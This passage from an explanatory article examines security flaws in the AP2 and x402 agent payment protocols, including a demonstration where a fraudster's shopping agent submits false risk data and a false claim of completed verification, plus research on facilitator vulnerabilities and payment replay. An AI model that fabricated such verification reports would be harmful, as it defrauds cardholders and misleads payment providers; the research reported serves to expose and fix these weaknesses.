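A better compromise is a narrow mandate for routine purchases that has a low limit and expires soon, with fresh approval for anything unusual. AP2 supports this. A merchant or credential provider that is unsure whether a basket meets the mandate's conditions can return an error that brings the user back to approve the exact purchase. A merchant that wants the sale has little reason to return that error, so the credential provider is the more promising place for this check. AP2 also recommends that agents notify users of automatic purchases and let them manage active mandates. A hostile SDK can suppress its own notifications, so the payment provider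 should send them too.

### Risk reports from the client

Payment companies also decide whether a transaction looks risky enough to require an extra check, such as a one-time code. AP2 has an optional field for this, `risk_data`. Aviv and colleagues found that in the public sample code, the shopping agent fills in this field and sends it with the mandate, and nothing checks where the values came from.

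In the demonstration, a fraudster with a stolen card number runs their own shopping agent. The agent reports a low risk score and falsely reports that the cardholder has already passed the extra check. The credential provider then releases the payment credential, and the processor skips the one-time code. Both rely on the client's own report, which is the same problem as with the `approved` field in the first section.

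AP2's specification allows risk data inside the Payment Mandate, where a signature covers it. This helps when the trusted surface signs the mandate. If the user is absent, the agent signs the closed mandate, and its signature gives no assurance that its own risk score is accurate. Aviv and colleagues therefore want payment companies to accept risk data only from an authorised source, such as the trusted surface.

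### Real use and flaws found so far

AP2 has had little visible use. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment at the time of their research, published in August 2026, and Google's public code implements only part of the protocol. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. In April, the alliance announced that it would develop standards for agent payments based on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent design (FIDO Alliance, 2026). PayPal has described how it could apply AP2, for instance by confirming consent with device keys and biometrics.

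x402 is already in wide use. Wang and colleagues cite a tracking site's count of over 150 million transactions, worth over $40 million, between more than 400,000 buyers and 80,000 sellers. The average payment is therefore about 27 cents. These figures don't show how many buyers are AI agents and how many are ordinary programs.

Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators that together handle 99% of x402 transactions. Each broke at least one of eight security rules, and the researchers found 31 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Some let a client get a service without paying, and others let an attacker take the facilitator's funds or run up its transaction fees. Coinbase and other operators acknowledged the problems and made changes. The researchers also examined 119 million past transactions, but they couldn't tell attacks from ordinary failures, so the losses are unknown.

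In a live test by Li and colleagues, a client used one payment to obtain a service 248 times. The blockchain transfers money only once per nonce, but the seller's server has to record the payment and the resource together before it delivers, as with a single-use refund approval.

Sellers can also lose money if they deliver before settlement. In one set of tests, up to 5.18% of such deliveries went unpaid because the payment later failed, even with honest facilitators. Waiting for settlement avoids most of this loss but makes every request slower.

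Both research teams describe x402's version 1 message format, so some of these flaws may not affect version 2. But version 2 also fails to link the payment to the resource, because the signature in the version 2 trace doesn't cover the resource.
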